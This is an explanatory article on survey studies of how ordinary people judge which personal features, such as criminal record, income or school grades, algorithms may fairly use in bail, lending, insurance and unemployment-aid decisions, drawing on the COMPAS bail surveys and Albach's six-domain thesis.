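# How ordinary people judge which information algorithms may fairly use in bail, lending, insurance and unemployment aid

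## What does it mean to ask whether a feature is fair?

Researchers who study the perceived fairness of features ask ordinary people whether it is fair for a decision system to use a particular piece of information about a person. These systems help judges decide whom to release on bail, banks decide who gets a loan, insurers set prices and public offices decide what help an unemployed person receives. The information includes income, criminal record, age, school grades and neighbourhood. Researchers began asking the public such questions around 2016, mostly in the United States, after a dispute over a computer program used in bail hearings made bias in automated decisions a public issue.

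A feature is one piece of information about a person that a decision system takes as input. Suppose a bank has records of several thousand old loans and knows which borrowers defaulted, that is, failed to pay the money back. A computer program searches the records for features that went together with default and gives each a weight. The result might be a formula like this one: start from 12 points, add 15 if the applicant missed a payment in the past two years, add 8 if the loan is larger than half a year's income, and subtract 5 if the applicant has held the same job for more than three years. The total is a risk score, an estimate of the chance of default in per cent. An applicant with a missed payment, a small loan and a steady job scores 12 + 15 − 5 = 22. If the bank refuses everyone above 20, this applicant gets no loan, and the missed payment is the reason, since the score without it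 would be 7. (A bank that dropped the feature would have to fit the formula again, and the other weights would shift.)

Real systems use more features and more complex formulas, and some label people high or low risk instead of giving a number. Either way, the result describes a group of people who are rated alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of a tool that puts a person's chance of reoffending at 0.7. The tool may be accurate if seven in ten people with that score reoffend, even if this person never does.

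### Two lenders with the same results

An applicant whom a bank turns down might complain that the bank rejects too many people like her. That complaint is about outcome fairness, the fairness of how decisions and errors are distributed across people or groups. She might also complain that the bank should not have considered a certain piece of information about her. That complaint is about process fairness, the fairness of how the bank reaches its decision, which here mainly means the fairness of the features it uses.

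Most of the technical literature deals with outcomes, and it usually compares protected groups, which are groups that the law shields from discrimination, for instance by race, sex, age or disability. Albach (2021), in *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, a master's thesis in computing science, went through the many definitions on offer. Three criteria come up again and again:

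- Equal rates of favourable decisions, or statistical parity: the lender approves the same share of applicants in each group.
- Equal error rates: the lender wrongly refuses the same share of good borrowers in each group, and wrongly approves the same share of bad ones.
- Calibration: a given score means the same thing in each group, so that if 20 in 100 women with a certain score default, 20 in 100 men with that score default too.

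Now take two imaginary lenders, Income Bank and Record Bank. Each has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and in both groups 80 of the 100 would repay. Income Bank approves everyone who earns more than a certain sum. Record Bank ignores income and approves everyone whose father has no criminal record. Let the two rules happen to predict equally well, so that at both banks, and in both groups, the decisions come out like this:

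| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Refused | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

In each group, both banks approve 80 per cent of applicants, refusing 10 per cent of the good borrowers (8 of 80) and approving 40 per cent of the bad ones (8 of 20). Of the people they approve in each group, 90 per cent repay. So both banks pass all three tests with the same results, and they are equally accurate. But the table doesn't show why many people who would accept a refusal from Income Bank would be outraged by one from Record Bank. Nobody chooses their father, and a father's conviction is a strange thing to hold against a borrower.

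The two banks' results do differ for individual people. Record Bank turns away a well-paid engineer whose father was convicted, and Income Bank lends to her. Some outcome criteria compare individuals and require similar treatment for similar people, but someone must first decide what makes two applicants similar. Saying that the engineer resembles other well-paid applicants more than she resembles other children of convicts assumes that income ought to count and a father's record ought not to. These criteria therefore still depend on a judgment about which features are fair to use.

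Record Bank is fictional, but a similar feature appears in COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending for US courts. Defendants assessed with it are asked whether either parent was ever arrested. Albach discusses redlining, in which lenders refuse loans to whole neighbourhoods, often poor ones with many minority residents. A credit score based only on address could be calibrated across protected groups and still treat a reliable borrower in a poor district as a bad risk, when her income or credit history might have shown otherwise.

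The table also assumes that the same share of each group would repay. Researchers call the share of a group that really has the predicted outcome its base rate, and base rates often differ. Suppose only 60 in 100 of group B would repay, and a bank keeps its error rates equal across the groups. It then approves 54 of the 60 good borrowers in group B and 16 of the 40 bad ones. That makes 70 approvals, against 80 in group A, and only 77 per cent of those 70 borrowers repay, against 90 per cent in group A. The bank therefore meets neither of the other two criteria. Mathematicians and computer scientists proved in 2016 that when base rates differ, no imperfect predictor can have both calibrated scores and equal error rates. The dispute over COMPAS involved this conflict. Journalists at ProPublica correctly calculated that the program wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk far more often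 than white defendants, and its maker answered, also correctly, that its predictions were equally accurate for both groups.

### Where the distinction comes from

Psychologists distinguished the fairness of a process from the fairness of its outcome decades before anyone applied the idea to software. As Bobocel and Gosse recount in *Procedural Justice*, early psychological research on justice dealt with the distribution of rewards. In the 1970s, the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker staged simulated legal disputes and varied whether the disputants or a third party, such as a judge, controlled the presentation of evidence and the verdict. Disputants preferred procedures that let them present their own evidence, even when the judge kept full control of the verdict, because they thought these procedures were fairer. Later researchers repeated the result many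 times, and found that people accept even unwelcome decisions more readily when they have had a say.

In 1980 another psychologist, Gerald Leventhal, proposed six rules by which people might judge a procedure. It should treat people consistently, suppress bias, use as much good information as possible, allow mistakes to be corrected, reflect the concerns of those it affects, and fit prevailing moral standards. He was largely guessing, though later studies supported much of the list. The rules about information and morality apply directly to features, and they can conflict. Using a father's criminal record can satisfy the first and break the second, so a person asked about Record Bank has to decide which matters more.

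Asking whether a feature is fair mostly leaves out the other rules of procedural fairness. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021), a review of surveys and experiments, noted that some computer scientists had narrowed procedural fairness to the choice of inputs, while social scientists typically also included things like consistency and the chance to have a decision reversed. Someone can therefore approve of every feature a bank uses and still think its procedure is unfair because the bank hears no appeals.

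In older work, Thibaut and Walker, like Leventhal, believed that people want fair procedures because fair procedures tend to bring fair results. If that is the only reason, a judgement about a feature is a prediction about outcomes, and the two kinds of fairness are less distinct than the example of the two banks suggests. The example cannot settle this, because it stipulates the results, while real respondents have to guess them.

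The idea reached machine learning in 2016, when Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues objected in *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* that existing definitions of fairness let the ends justify the means. They likened process fairness to the view in moral philosophy that some acts are wrong regardless of their consequences, and outcome fairness to the utilitarian view that consequences decide what is right. They also pointed out that the law distinguishes treating someone worse because of their group (direct discrimination) from applying a rule that happens to disadvantage one group more (indirect discrimination). Their own survey offered some evidence that the public makes similar distinctions, as a strong majority thought it fair to use a defendant's criminal history to predict reoffending but unfair to use the family's. The paper also proposed a formal measure of process fairness, based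 on the share of people who accept every feature a predictor uses.

### Asking people

Research on fair algorithms is mostly normative: it sets out how decisions ought to be made, often as a mathematical condition that a program must meet. Descriptive research finds out what people actually think. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues presented their bail survey as descriptive, and objected that normative studies tend to assume a social consensus about fairness without checking that it exists. A single rule can combine both approaches. "Do not use unfair features" is a normative principle, but as Albach observes, it takes on descriptive content when the list of unfair features comes from a public survey. Whether to draw up the list that way is again a normative question, and a survey alone can't answer it, because most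 people could be wrong about what is fair.

Albach surveyed 2,157 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, between November 2019 and June 2020. The survey covered six domains, or kinds of decision, such as bail and lending. For a typical question, people in the loan group first read that banks often use computer programs to predict whether an applicant will default. They then rated, one feature at a time, how fair it is to "determine an applicant's eligibility for a loan" from the applicant's income, age, gender, credit history and other features. The possible answers were very unfair, unfair, somewhat unfair, neutral, somewhat fair, fair and very fair.

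In the bail survey, which ran in September and October 2017, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues used the seven points slightly differently, asking people how strongly they agreed or disagreed that using a given feature is fair. For much of the analysis, they counted 1 to 3 as unfair, 4 as neutral and 5 to 7 as fair.

An answer on a seven-point scale shows which side a person is on and how strongly. Reducing the scale to "fair" or "unfair" discards that strength, so mild doubt about a feature counts the same as disgust. Averaging can hide disagreement. If five people answer 1 and five answer 7, the mean is 4, the same as if all ten pick the midpoint, so it is useful to see the spread of the answers as well. A rating also doesn't show the reason behind it. Two people may both mark a father's criminal record "very unfair", one because she thinks it useless for predicting default and the other because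 she thinks it useful but wrong to use. New evidence about its accuracy might change the first person's rating but shouldn't change the second's.

Few researchers had asked such questions when the main reviews came out. Starke and colleagues searched the databases in March 2021, screened 2,566 publications and kept 39 empirical studies of how people perceive the fairness of algorithms. Six of these looked at input features, while many more dealt with outcomes, explanations, or whether people prefer a human to a machine. Twenty-three of the 39 studies took place in the United States and eleven concerned criminal justice, so there was very little evidence on, for example, what Polish jobseekers thought about the use of their age. *Fairness perceptions of algorithmic decision-making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the review, covered 58 studies, still almost all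 from Western democracies.

The wider field has grown quickly since. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) collected 251 publications on public attitudes to AI, the earliest from 2011, and more than half dated from 2023 or 2024. Nearly 60 per cent relied on surveys. The largest group, 99 publications, dealt with AI in general, and only 18 dealt with automated decision-making, so the growth has added less to what is known about features than the total suggests. Biały and colleagues also used different search terms from Starke's team, so the difference between the two reviews' totals doesn't measure how much the field has grown. In 2024 Estornell, Zhang and colleagues still wrote, in *The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness*, that the effect of feature choice on perceived fairness had received "somewhat less attention" than other questions.

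Repeated measurements are even rarer. Van Berkel, Sarsenbayeva and Goncalves (2023), in *The methodology of studying fairness perceptions in Artificial Intelligence*, examined 200 papers from two computing conferences and found that in most of them, researchers had questioned participants only once. The bail answers date from 2017 and the loan answers from 2019 and 2020, when few respondents had knowingly used a powerful AI system. A single round of questions cannot show whether the same people would give the same answers today.

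## Which features do people call fair in bail decisions, and why?

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The defendant is still legally innocent, and the judge mainly weighs the risk that he will commit an offence while free or fail to return to court. Courts in Broward County, Florida, had COMPAS scores to help with this decision. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues based their survey of September and October 2017 on that setting.

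### What COMPAS asks

COMPAS draws on official records, an interview and a questionnaire for the defendant. In *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*, an evaluation for a county sheriff, Blomberg, Bales and colleagues (2010) counted 22 scales in five groups: criminal involvement, relationships and lifestyle, personality and attitudes, family, and social exclusion. The program gave each defendant three scores from 1 to 10, for the risk of violence, of any reoffending and of failing to appear in court. If the combined score was 8 or more, the county's rules recommended electronic monitoring. The judge still made the decision, and Blomberg and colleagues could not tell how much he relied on the scores.

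Each customer chooses which scales to use, and a bail score needs far fewer questions than the full questionnaire. Broward's pretrial unit used the scales on charges and criminal record, violence, past non-compliance, drug use, unstable housing, education and work. It used none on personality, attitudes, family, friends, neighbourhood or social life. In its 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant, the company behind COMPAS, said the risk score has six inputs. According to the company, most of the questionnaire's 137 items concern a person's needs and are not used to predict risk.

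A fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019) lists eight inputs for a COMPAS pretrial scale that two California counties used. Five concern charges, past jail terms and conduct during earlier releases, and the other three are drug abuse, time in the neighbourhood and employment. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *COMPAS Pretrial Case Manager* describes a different version, from 2013, with twelve items and a section on family.

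### Ten features, 576 people

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues took ten features from the categories of the full questionnaire and illustrated each with one sample question. Respondents read that judges in Broward County had started using a computer program to help with bail decisions, and that the program considered, for instance, the safety of the defendant's neighbourhood. They saw the sample question ("Is there much crime in your neighborhood?") and then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with a statement that began "It is fair to determine if a person can be released on bail" and then named the feature. Everyone rated all ten features, in random order. Later studies, including *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), a survey of 329 people, reused both the scenario and the wording.

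The respondents were 196 Mechanical Turk workers and 380 people supplied by a recruitment firm and chosen to resemble the US census. Mechanical Turk workers tend to answer carefully, but they differ from the country as a whole. In this group, 57 per cent called themselves liberal and 51 per cent had a college degree, compared with about 33 and 30 per cent of Americans. The recruitment firm's group came within five percentage points of the population on sex, education and politics, though white respondents were overrepresented.

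The table gives the Mechanical Turk workers' ratings, grouped as before into unfair (1 to 3), neutral (4) and fair (5 to 7). Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding. The last column is a consensus score, which ranges from 0 (answers spread evenly across the three categories) to 1 (everyone agrees).

| Feature | Subject of the sample question | Mean | Unfair (%) | Neutral (%) | Fair (%) | Consensus |
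|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | Seriousness of the charge | 6.38 | 3 | 3 | 95 | 0.78 |
| Own criminal history | Parole violations | 6.37 | 3 | 3 | 94 | 0.75 |
| Substance abuse | Hard drugs as a juvenile | 4.84 | 24 | 7 | 68 | 0.28 |
| Stability of employment and living situation | Trouble paying bills | 4.49 | 29 | 9 | 62 | 0.20 |
| Personality | Skill at "sweet talking" people | 3.87 | 44 | 10 | 46 | 0.14 |
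| Criminal attitudes | Whether a hungry person may steal | 3.63 | 51 | 9 | 40 | 0.15 |
| Neighbourhood safety | Crime in the area | 3.14 | 64 | 7 | 30 | 0.25 |
| Criminal history of family and friends | Friends' arrests | 2.78 | 67 | 7 | 26 | 0.27 |
| Quality of social life and free time | Feeling left out | 2.70 | 70 | 7 | 23 | 0.29 |
| Education and school behaviour | High school grades | 2.70 | 71 | 8 | 21 | 0.29 |

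Nearly everyone accepted the two features that concern what the defendant has done or is accused of doing. Approval fell steadily across the other eight, and a majority called five of the ten features unfair. US anti-discrimination law does not restrict the use of those five, none of which is race or sex. The researchers concluded that the public's worries about unfair algorithms go well beyond discrimination.

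The count of five is slightly uncertain. In a sample of 196, a figure of 51 per cent has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the majority against criminal attitudes could be due to chance. The census-matched respondents ranked the features in much the same order, but they agreed with one another less and were more likely to call a feature fair. The sample questions may also have affected the ratings. A person who finds it absurd to ask defendants about sweet-talking might rate "personality" as a whole less fair than they would have with a different example.

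Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also wrote that a majority of respondents thought half of the features COMPAS uses were unfair. That is true of the questionnaire, but education was the only one of the five unpopular features on the list that Blomberg and colleagues gave for Broward's pretrial unit in 2010. Respondents judged the program as the researchers described it, so their ratings are good evidence of what they think about such features, but much weaker evidence that they would object to the score a Broward judge actually saw.

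### How the consensus score works

The consensus score is 1 minus the Shannon entropy of people's answers, which measures how spread out the answers are. To calculate the entropy, the share *p* of people who gave each answer is multiplied by the logarithm of 1/*p*, and the results are added up. With three possible answers, using logarithms to base 3 makes the entropy range from 0, when everyone chooses the same answer, to 1, when a third of people choose each.

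| Answer | Current charges | Personality |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair | 0.03 × 3.192 = 0.096 | 0.44 × 0.747 = 0.329 |
| Neutral | 0.03 × 3.192 = 0.096 | 0.10 × 2.096 = 0.210 |
| Fair | 0.95 × 0.047 = 0.044 | 0.46 × 0.707 = 0.325 |
| Sum | 0.236 | 0.864 |
| Consensus (1 − sum) | 0.76 | 0.14 |

The published score for current charges is 0.78, and the small difference comes from rounding in the shares. The same calculation works on all seven points of the scale, with logarithms to base 7. Current charges then score 0.46 and personality scores 0.02, which is close to the lowest possible score.

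These scores can mislead because entropy ignores the order of the answers. If half of the respondents called a feature fair, half called it unfair and nobody was neutral, they would be as divided as possible. Yet the three-category score would be 0.37, higher than the 0.29 for education, where 71 per cent were on the same side. On the seven-point scale, a sample split evenly between 1 and 7 would score 0.64, well above the 0.46 for current charges, where people differed mostly over how strongly they approved. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues thought it perhaps surprising that consensus was low even for the features that people rated least fair, and wondered whether society was still forming a view. The low consensus is somewhat less surprising given that around 70 per cent were against these features, which is a clear majority but far from the near-unanimity over current charges.

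### Race, sex and age

The ten features did not include race, sex or age. In *Evidence-based sentencing*, Scurich and Monahan (2016) had already asked more than 600 people, weighted to represent the US population, about using these in prison sentencing. A state could use factors that predict reoffending to give shorter sentences to people who are unlikely to offend again. The researchers asked whether respondents would support shorter sentences for older offenders than for younger ones, for women than for men, and for white offenders than for Black ones, all else being equal.

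More than three quarters of respondents opposed using race, almost half were open to using sex, and more than three quarters were open to using age. Fewer than 3 per cent had no settled opinion. Respondents' demographics and politics were at most weakly related to their answers.

People don't choose their age, sex or race, so lack of choice can't explain why approval varies so much among the three, though it may matter elsewhere. The design of the questions may explain some of the variation. In the race question, white offenders got the advantage, so respondents could have objected to using race at all or to Black offenders spending longer in prison as a result.

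Bail surveys show a similar gap between race and sex. In July 2020, Nyarko, Goel and Sommers surveyed a representative sample of 1,009 US adults for *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*. They asked some respondents to choose between a risk tool that ignores a defendant's race and one that considers it, and asked others to make the same choice about sex. Among those who received no further information, 90 per cent preferred the race-blind tool, most of them strongly, while 65 per cent preferred the sex-blind one. Each figure comes from only about 60 people, so both are rough, especially the second. Many of those who wanted the tool to consider sex said that women commit fewer crimes and should benefit from that.

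Nicholas Scurich and Daniel Krauss surveyed 420 Californians about a state law that would have replaced cash bail with risk algorithms. They ran the survey less than a year before the law was due to take effect in October 2019. *Bail reform*, Palo Alto University's summary of the study, reports that respondents were open to most risk factors but considered a defendant's age less important than the others. Only 16 per cent expected the new system to reduce racial and economic disparities.

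### Eight reasons a feature might be fair or unfair

To explain such answers, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues listed eight properties that a respondent might see in a feature. Three come from the law of evidence. Courts admit only evidence that someone can assess reliably, and it is doubtful that asking defendants about hungry people who steal reliably measures their attitudes to crime. Evidence must also be relevant to the case, and a respondent might think school grades are not. US courts exclude evidence from illegal searches and wiretaps, and respondents might likewise object to the use of private information, such as whether a defendant took drugs as a juvenile.

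The fourth property, volitionality, comes from luck egalitarianism, a position in political philosophy which holds that people should answer for their choices but should not suffer for circumstances they never chose, such as having a parent with an arrest record. The researchers asked respondents whether a person can change the feature "by making a choice or decision", which is slightly different from asking whether the person chose it. A defendant cannot now change the grades he got at sixteen, even if he got them by choosing not to study.

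The other four concern causes and effects:

- Causing the outcome: the feature itself makes a defendant more likely to break the terms of bail. This idea comes from research on causal reasoning in fair algorithms. Unemployment might drive someone to steal, for example, or it might merely be common among people who steal for other reasons.
- Causing a vicious cycle: using the feature makes matters worse, as research on poverty and crime warns. If courts jail people for longer because their friends have criminal records, those people will leave jail with more such friends.
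- Causing disparity: using the feature harms a protected group. The idea comes from disparate impact, the American legal doctrine against indirect discrimination.
- Being caused by group membership: the feature partly results from belonging to a protected group and can stand in for it. This idea comes from work on indirect discrimination in economics and political science.

In a pilot survey, the researchers asked people to rate the ten features and then pick their reasons from this list. Relevance came up in 74 per cent of responses, and reliability and causing the outcome each came up in more than 40 per cent. Every property appeared in at least 15 per cent. Fewer than 3 per cent of responses used the "other" box. The researchers took this as a sign that the list was nearly complete, but it is weak evidence because ticking a ready-made reason takes less effort than writing one.

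### From beliefs to a verdict

The researchers theorize that people judge a feature in two stages. They first assess its properties, such as whether it is relevant, private or a cause of crime. Then they weigh those properties against each other to decide whether using the feature is fair. The first stage seems to be factual and the second moral, so two people can disagree about a feature because they see it differently or because they care about different things.

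In the main survey, respondents rated each feature's fairness and its eight properties from 1 to 7. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that weights and adds up the property ratings to estimate the probability that a person will call the feature fair. They fitted it on half of the data and tested it on the rest, counting neutral answers as fair. It correctly predicted 88 per cent of the fairness judgements for the Mechanical Turk workers and 87 per cent for the census-matched sample. Using the same weights for everyone, it predicted at least eight of the ten judgements correctly for more than 85 per cent of the Mechanical Turk workers.

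A second regression, on both samples together, estimated how much each property matters when the others stay the same. Each weight is an odds ratio, the number by which the odds multiply when the property's rating goes up by one point. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For relevance, the odds ratio is 2.47.

Each additional point of rated relevance multiplies the odds that a person calls a feature fair by 2.47. For someone who is as likely to call a feature fair as unfair, the odds are 1 to 1. If she rated the feature one point more relevant, the odds would be 2.47 to 1, and her chance of calling it fair would be 2.47 / (2.47 + 1), or 71 per cent. A second point would bring the odds to 6.1 to 1 and the chance to 86 per cent. An additional point changes the chance less for someone who is already nearly sure. At 90 per cent the odds are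 9 to 1, and one more point raises the chance only to 96 per cent.

| Property, rated one point higher | Odds ratio | Chance of "fair", starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2.47 | 71% |
| Causes the outcome | 1.29 | 56% |
| Reliability | 1.27 | 56% |
| Volitionality | 1.18 | 54% |
| Caused by group membership | 1.03 (not significant) | 51% |
| Privacy | 0.95 | 49% |
| Causes disparity | 0.95 (not significant) | 49% |
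| Causes a vicious cycle | 0.84 | 46% |

Relevance had by far the largest effect on whether respondents called a feature fair, while the two properties closest to discrimination had no measurable effect of their own. Respondents may still have cared about discrimination. Someone who thinks neighbourhood safety is a stand-in for race may call it irrelevant for that reason, and the objection would then appear in the regression as an effect of relevance. It is also unclear what respondents meant by "relevant", which can mean "useful for prediction" or "right to consider".

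### Do people disagree about facts or about values?

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that disagreement about fairness comes largely from the first stage, where people assess the properties differently, and that people then reason from those assessments in much the same way. Suppose two people apply the same moral weights and rate neighbourhood safety alike on seven properties, but one gives it 2 for relevance and the other gives it 6. The formula multiplies the odds of calling a feature fair by 2.47 for each point of relevance, so a four-point difference multiplies them by about 37. If the first person has a 20 per cent chance of calling the feature fair, the second has a 90 per cent chance, so they will probably reach opposite verdicts.

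The researchers had three pieces of evidence. Respondents disagreed about the features' properties, most of all about the causal ones. A single formula predicted most people's verdicts from their ratings of those properties. Although the formula gives everyone the same weights, its predicted verdicts split on roughly the same features as the real ones. The researchers concluded that if data could settle what a feature causes, people who reason the same way might come to agree on whether it is fair.

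The formula predicts 88 per cent of verdicts correctly. Always predicting the majority verdict for each feature, such as fair for current charges and unfair for school behaviour, would be right 72 per cent of the time, going by the Mechanical Turk workers' ratings. Knowing how people rate the eight properties therefore removes a bit more than half of the errors, cutting them from 28 to 12 in every 100 verdicts. A good deal of disagreement remains, which might come from different values, properties missing from the list or careless answers.

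The formula also gets about 16 per cent of the "unfair" verdicts wrong, compared with 8 per cent of the rest. When people chose 3, the mildest objection, it is wrong 36 per cent of the time. Its success doesn't show that everyone uses the same weights, because relevance matters so much that the formula could do well even if people gave very different weights to privacy, for example. A direct test would let the weights vary from person to person and see whether the predictions improved, though ten verdicts per person is very little data for that.

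The emphasis on causal beliefs is harder to defend. People disagreed most about whether a feature is caused by group membership and whether it leads to disparity, but neither property has measurable weight in the model, so these disagreements can explain little of the difference in people's fairness verdicts. Beliefs about whether a feature causes the outcome do have weight, but a one-point difference in rated relevance shifts the odds of a "fair" verdict as much as a 3.5-point difference in rated causation. Relevance could therefore best account for the disagreement about fairness, and the researchers did not class it as causal. Causal beliefs might still matter indirectly, because people who think unemployment leads to crime have a reason to call unemployment relevant.

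In the two-stage theory, people judge a feature's properties first and then its fairness, but the order could also be reversed. A person who dislikes the use of school grades might call them irrelevant because she dislikes it. To guard against this, the researchers varied whether the fairness question came before or after the others, and in a second pilot they asked about the properties without mentioning fairness. The ratings barely changed. But this rules out only an effect of being asked about fairness. People can feel that a feature is unfair without being asked, and that feeling could influence their ratings in both surveys.

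An experiment can provide better evidence by changing what people believe and checking whether their judgments change too. In their 2020 survey, Nyarko and colleagues had some respondents, picked at random, first read a short passage on how ignoring race can hurt Black defendants. According to the passage, police often arrest Black men for minor violations and let white men go, so three earlier arrests are weaker evidence that a Black defendant is dangerous. A tool that considers the arrests but not race will therefore overestimate his risk. A similar passage explained that a tool that ignores sex overestimates the risk from women, who commit less violent crime.

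Support for using race and sex rose substantially after people read the passages. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer the tool that ignores the feature) to 3 (strongly prefer the tool that uses it), the average rose to near 0 for both. The passages had a similar effect when the researchers repeated the experiment with 209 computer scientists and 249 practising lawyers.

Each passage ended by declaring that the blind tool discriminates, and some readers may have responded to that accusation. Other respondents saw only numbers, such as a hypothetical study in which the blind tool released 50 of every 100 Black defendants and the race-specific tool released 70. In these groups, support for the race-specific tool grew with the number of Black defendants it would release, but it stayed lower than among respondents who read a passage. Respondents who learned that the race-specific tool would release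 fewer Black defendants answered almost exactly like those given no information, which suggests that many people already assume using race will harm Black defendants.

So beliefs about facts do drive some judgments of fairness, as Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had inferred. But the belief that mattered here was about harm to a protected group, which had no measurable effect in their regression. Most likely, the weight people give to each belief depends on the feature they are judging. Someone asked about race will almost certainly think of protected groups, which may hardly occur to someone asked about school grades. The researchers had warned that their odds ratios might not hold in other scenarios.

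An average close to 0 also means that many respondents still preferred the blind tool after reading that it would keep more Black defendants or more women in jail. Perhaps they didn't believe this. If they did, they disagreed with the other respondents about values, and better data on what race or sex predicts would not have settled the disagreement.

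## Do people reason alike about bail, loans, insurance and unemployment aid?

Bail is unusual because a judge can jail someone who is legally innocent, whereas a bank decides whether to lend to people who ask and an unemployment office decides whom to help. People might hold these decisions to different standards of fairness, which would make the bail surveys a poor guide to the other decisions. To find out, Albach repeated the survey of Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in six domains. Albach and James Wright, the thesis supervisor, presented the work at a conference on economics and computation in July 2021.

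### Six decisions and 56 features

Albach ran several surveys between November 2019 and June 2020. The comparison of domains comes mainly from the first, in which 485 experienced Mechanical Turk workers took part for $5 each. Each worker answered questions about one randomly chosen domain, so each domain had about 80 respondents. They rated the fairness of eight to ten features and the extent to which each had the eight properties from the bail survey, such as relevance and privacy.

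| Domain | "How fair is it" to use the feature to... | Features | Where the features came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | decide whether a person can go free before trial | 10 | The COMPAS questionnaire |
| Child protection | decide whether to investigate a tip about a family | 10 | A screening program in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania |
| Hospital care | give a patient extra care to prevent readmission | 8 | PARR, a program that predicts readmission |
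| Insurance | set an applicant's rates | 8 | Insurers' online quote forms |
| Loans | decide whether an applicant is eligible | 10 | Information that banks may use |
| Unemployment aid | decide whether a person is eligible | 10 | A Polish government system |

The questions followed the same pattern in every domain. In a pilot survey, it made no significant difference whether the scenario mentioned machine learning.

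Some of the questions were vague. The insurance scenario mentioned the applicant's "car or home", yet one of the features was a history of major health conditions, which matters a great deal for health insurance but hardly at all for home insurance. People who disagreed about that feature may simply have been thinking of different kinds of insurance. In the child protection questions, respondents rated the parents' "demographics" but were told only that this excluded race.

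The list of properties was drawn up for bail, so Albach ran another pilot to test whether it suited other decisions. In it, 425 workers explained each fairness rating by ticking properties or writing their own reason. In every domain, at least 30 per cent of respondents used each property. Fewer than 9 per cent wrote a reason, and most of those reasons reworded a property on the list. The list therefore seems to suit the new domains about as well as it suits bail.

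### Where people agree

Respondents disagreed about most features. On the consensus score from the bail survey, where 1 means everyone agrees, only 10 of the 56 features scored above 0.5, and 30 scored below 0.3.

Five of the ten high scores were in lending. Two were in bail (current charges and criminal history), one was in hospital care (major health conditions), and two were in child protection (the child's earlier contact with the service and the behavioural health history of everyone named in the tip). No feature in insurance or unemployment aid reached 0.5. The table shows the scores for lending, insurance and unemployment aid, with a dash where Albach did not ask about a feature.

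| Feature | Loans | Insurance | Unemployment aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.90 | – | – |
| Employment status | 0.75 | 0.15 | – |
| Credit history | 0.73 | 0.20 | – |
| Loan amount | 0.72 | – | – |
| Gender | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Value of property owned | 0.39 | – | – |
| Age | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Education | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Number of dependents | 0.09 | – | – |
| Marital and family status | 0.08 | 0.20 | – |
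| Major health conditions | – | 0.20 | – |
| Place of residence | – | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Work history, last five years | – | – | 0.44 |
| Professional skills | – | – | 0.32 |
| Time spent unemployed | – | – | 0.17 |
| Degree of disability | – | – | 0.16 |
| Initiative | – | – | 0.13 |
| Reason for wanting a job, other than income | – | – | 0.04 |

We can estimate from a feature's score how many people gave the same answer about it. For income to score 0.90, about 98 per cent of the loan group must have agreed. For employment status, credit history and the loan amount, more than 90 per cent must have. But credit history scored only 0.20 for insurance, so at most two thirds can have agreed there. Health conditions scored 0.76 in hospital care and 0.20 in insurance. People evidently judge the same feature differently in different domains.

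A consensus score shows how much people agree, but not whether they think using a piece of information is fair. Income and gender both score high in lending, presumably because nearly everyone thinks it fair for a bank to consider income and most people think it unfair to consider gender, but the scores would be the same if those views were reversed. Education scored 0.29 in Albach's bail survey and 0.27 in unemployment aid. In the 2017 bail survey, a similar feature, education and school behaviour, also scored 0.29, and 71 per cent of respondents called it unfair. The score for unemployment aid could come from a majority of about the same size either for or against using education.

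The average score was 0.46 in lending and 0.23 in insurance. Albach suggests that lending scored higher because several of its features, such as income, are directly about money. The average therefore depends heavily on which features a researcher includes. If the lending survey had asked only about age, education, dependents and marital status, lending would have looked like the most divisive of the six domains.

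Low agreement might also come from opinions about the decision itself. Someone who thinks insurers should charge everyone the same will object to almost any feature, however relevant. Albach didn't ask whether people approved of the six kinds of decision. A later survey, *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), had some participants first rate the fairness of the decision-making domain, which would have been useful here.

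Opinions about bail, where a direct comparison is possible, changed little in more than two years. Among Mechanical Turk workers, eight of the ten features scored within 0.04 of their 2017 values. The largest change was for the criminal history of friends and family, which rose from 0.27 to 0.43. The newer survey had only about 80 respondents, so part of that rise could be chance.

People disagreed even more about the properties of features than about their fairness. Of the 448 combinations of a feature and a property, only 44 had an agreement score above 0.5, and agreement was highest on relevance and reliability. People also tended to agree about the fairness of features whose properties they agreed on, with a correlation of 0.72 (1 would be a perfect match). Albach took this as support for the theory that people judge a feature's fairness by its properties. The pattern fits that theory,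 but it would also appear if some features were clearer than others. For example, "initiative" can mean many things, so people will agree less about it than about income, whether they are rating properties or fairness.

### Using one domain to predict another

Albach's main test of whether people reason alike used logistic regression to predict verdicts from property ratings, as in the bail survey. Within each domain, Albach fitted the weights to a random half of the answers, tested them on the other half, and repeated this 1,000 times with different halves. Albach left out neutral answers.

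Albach tested whether weights fitted to one domain could predict judgments in another. The same formula can be applied to both because its weights are for properties such as relevance and privacy, not for particular features such as credit history. Suppose a woman in the loan group rates credit history 7 for relevance, 3 for privacy and so on. The program multiplies her ratings by the weights from bail, adds the results and predicts whether she called credit history fair. If people weighed the properties differently for loans, the weights from bail would often give the wrong prediction.

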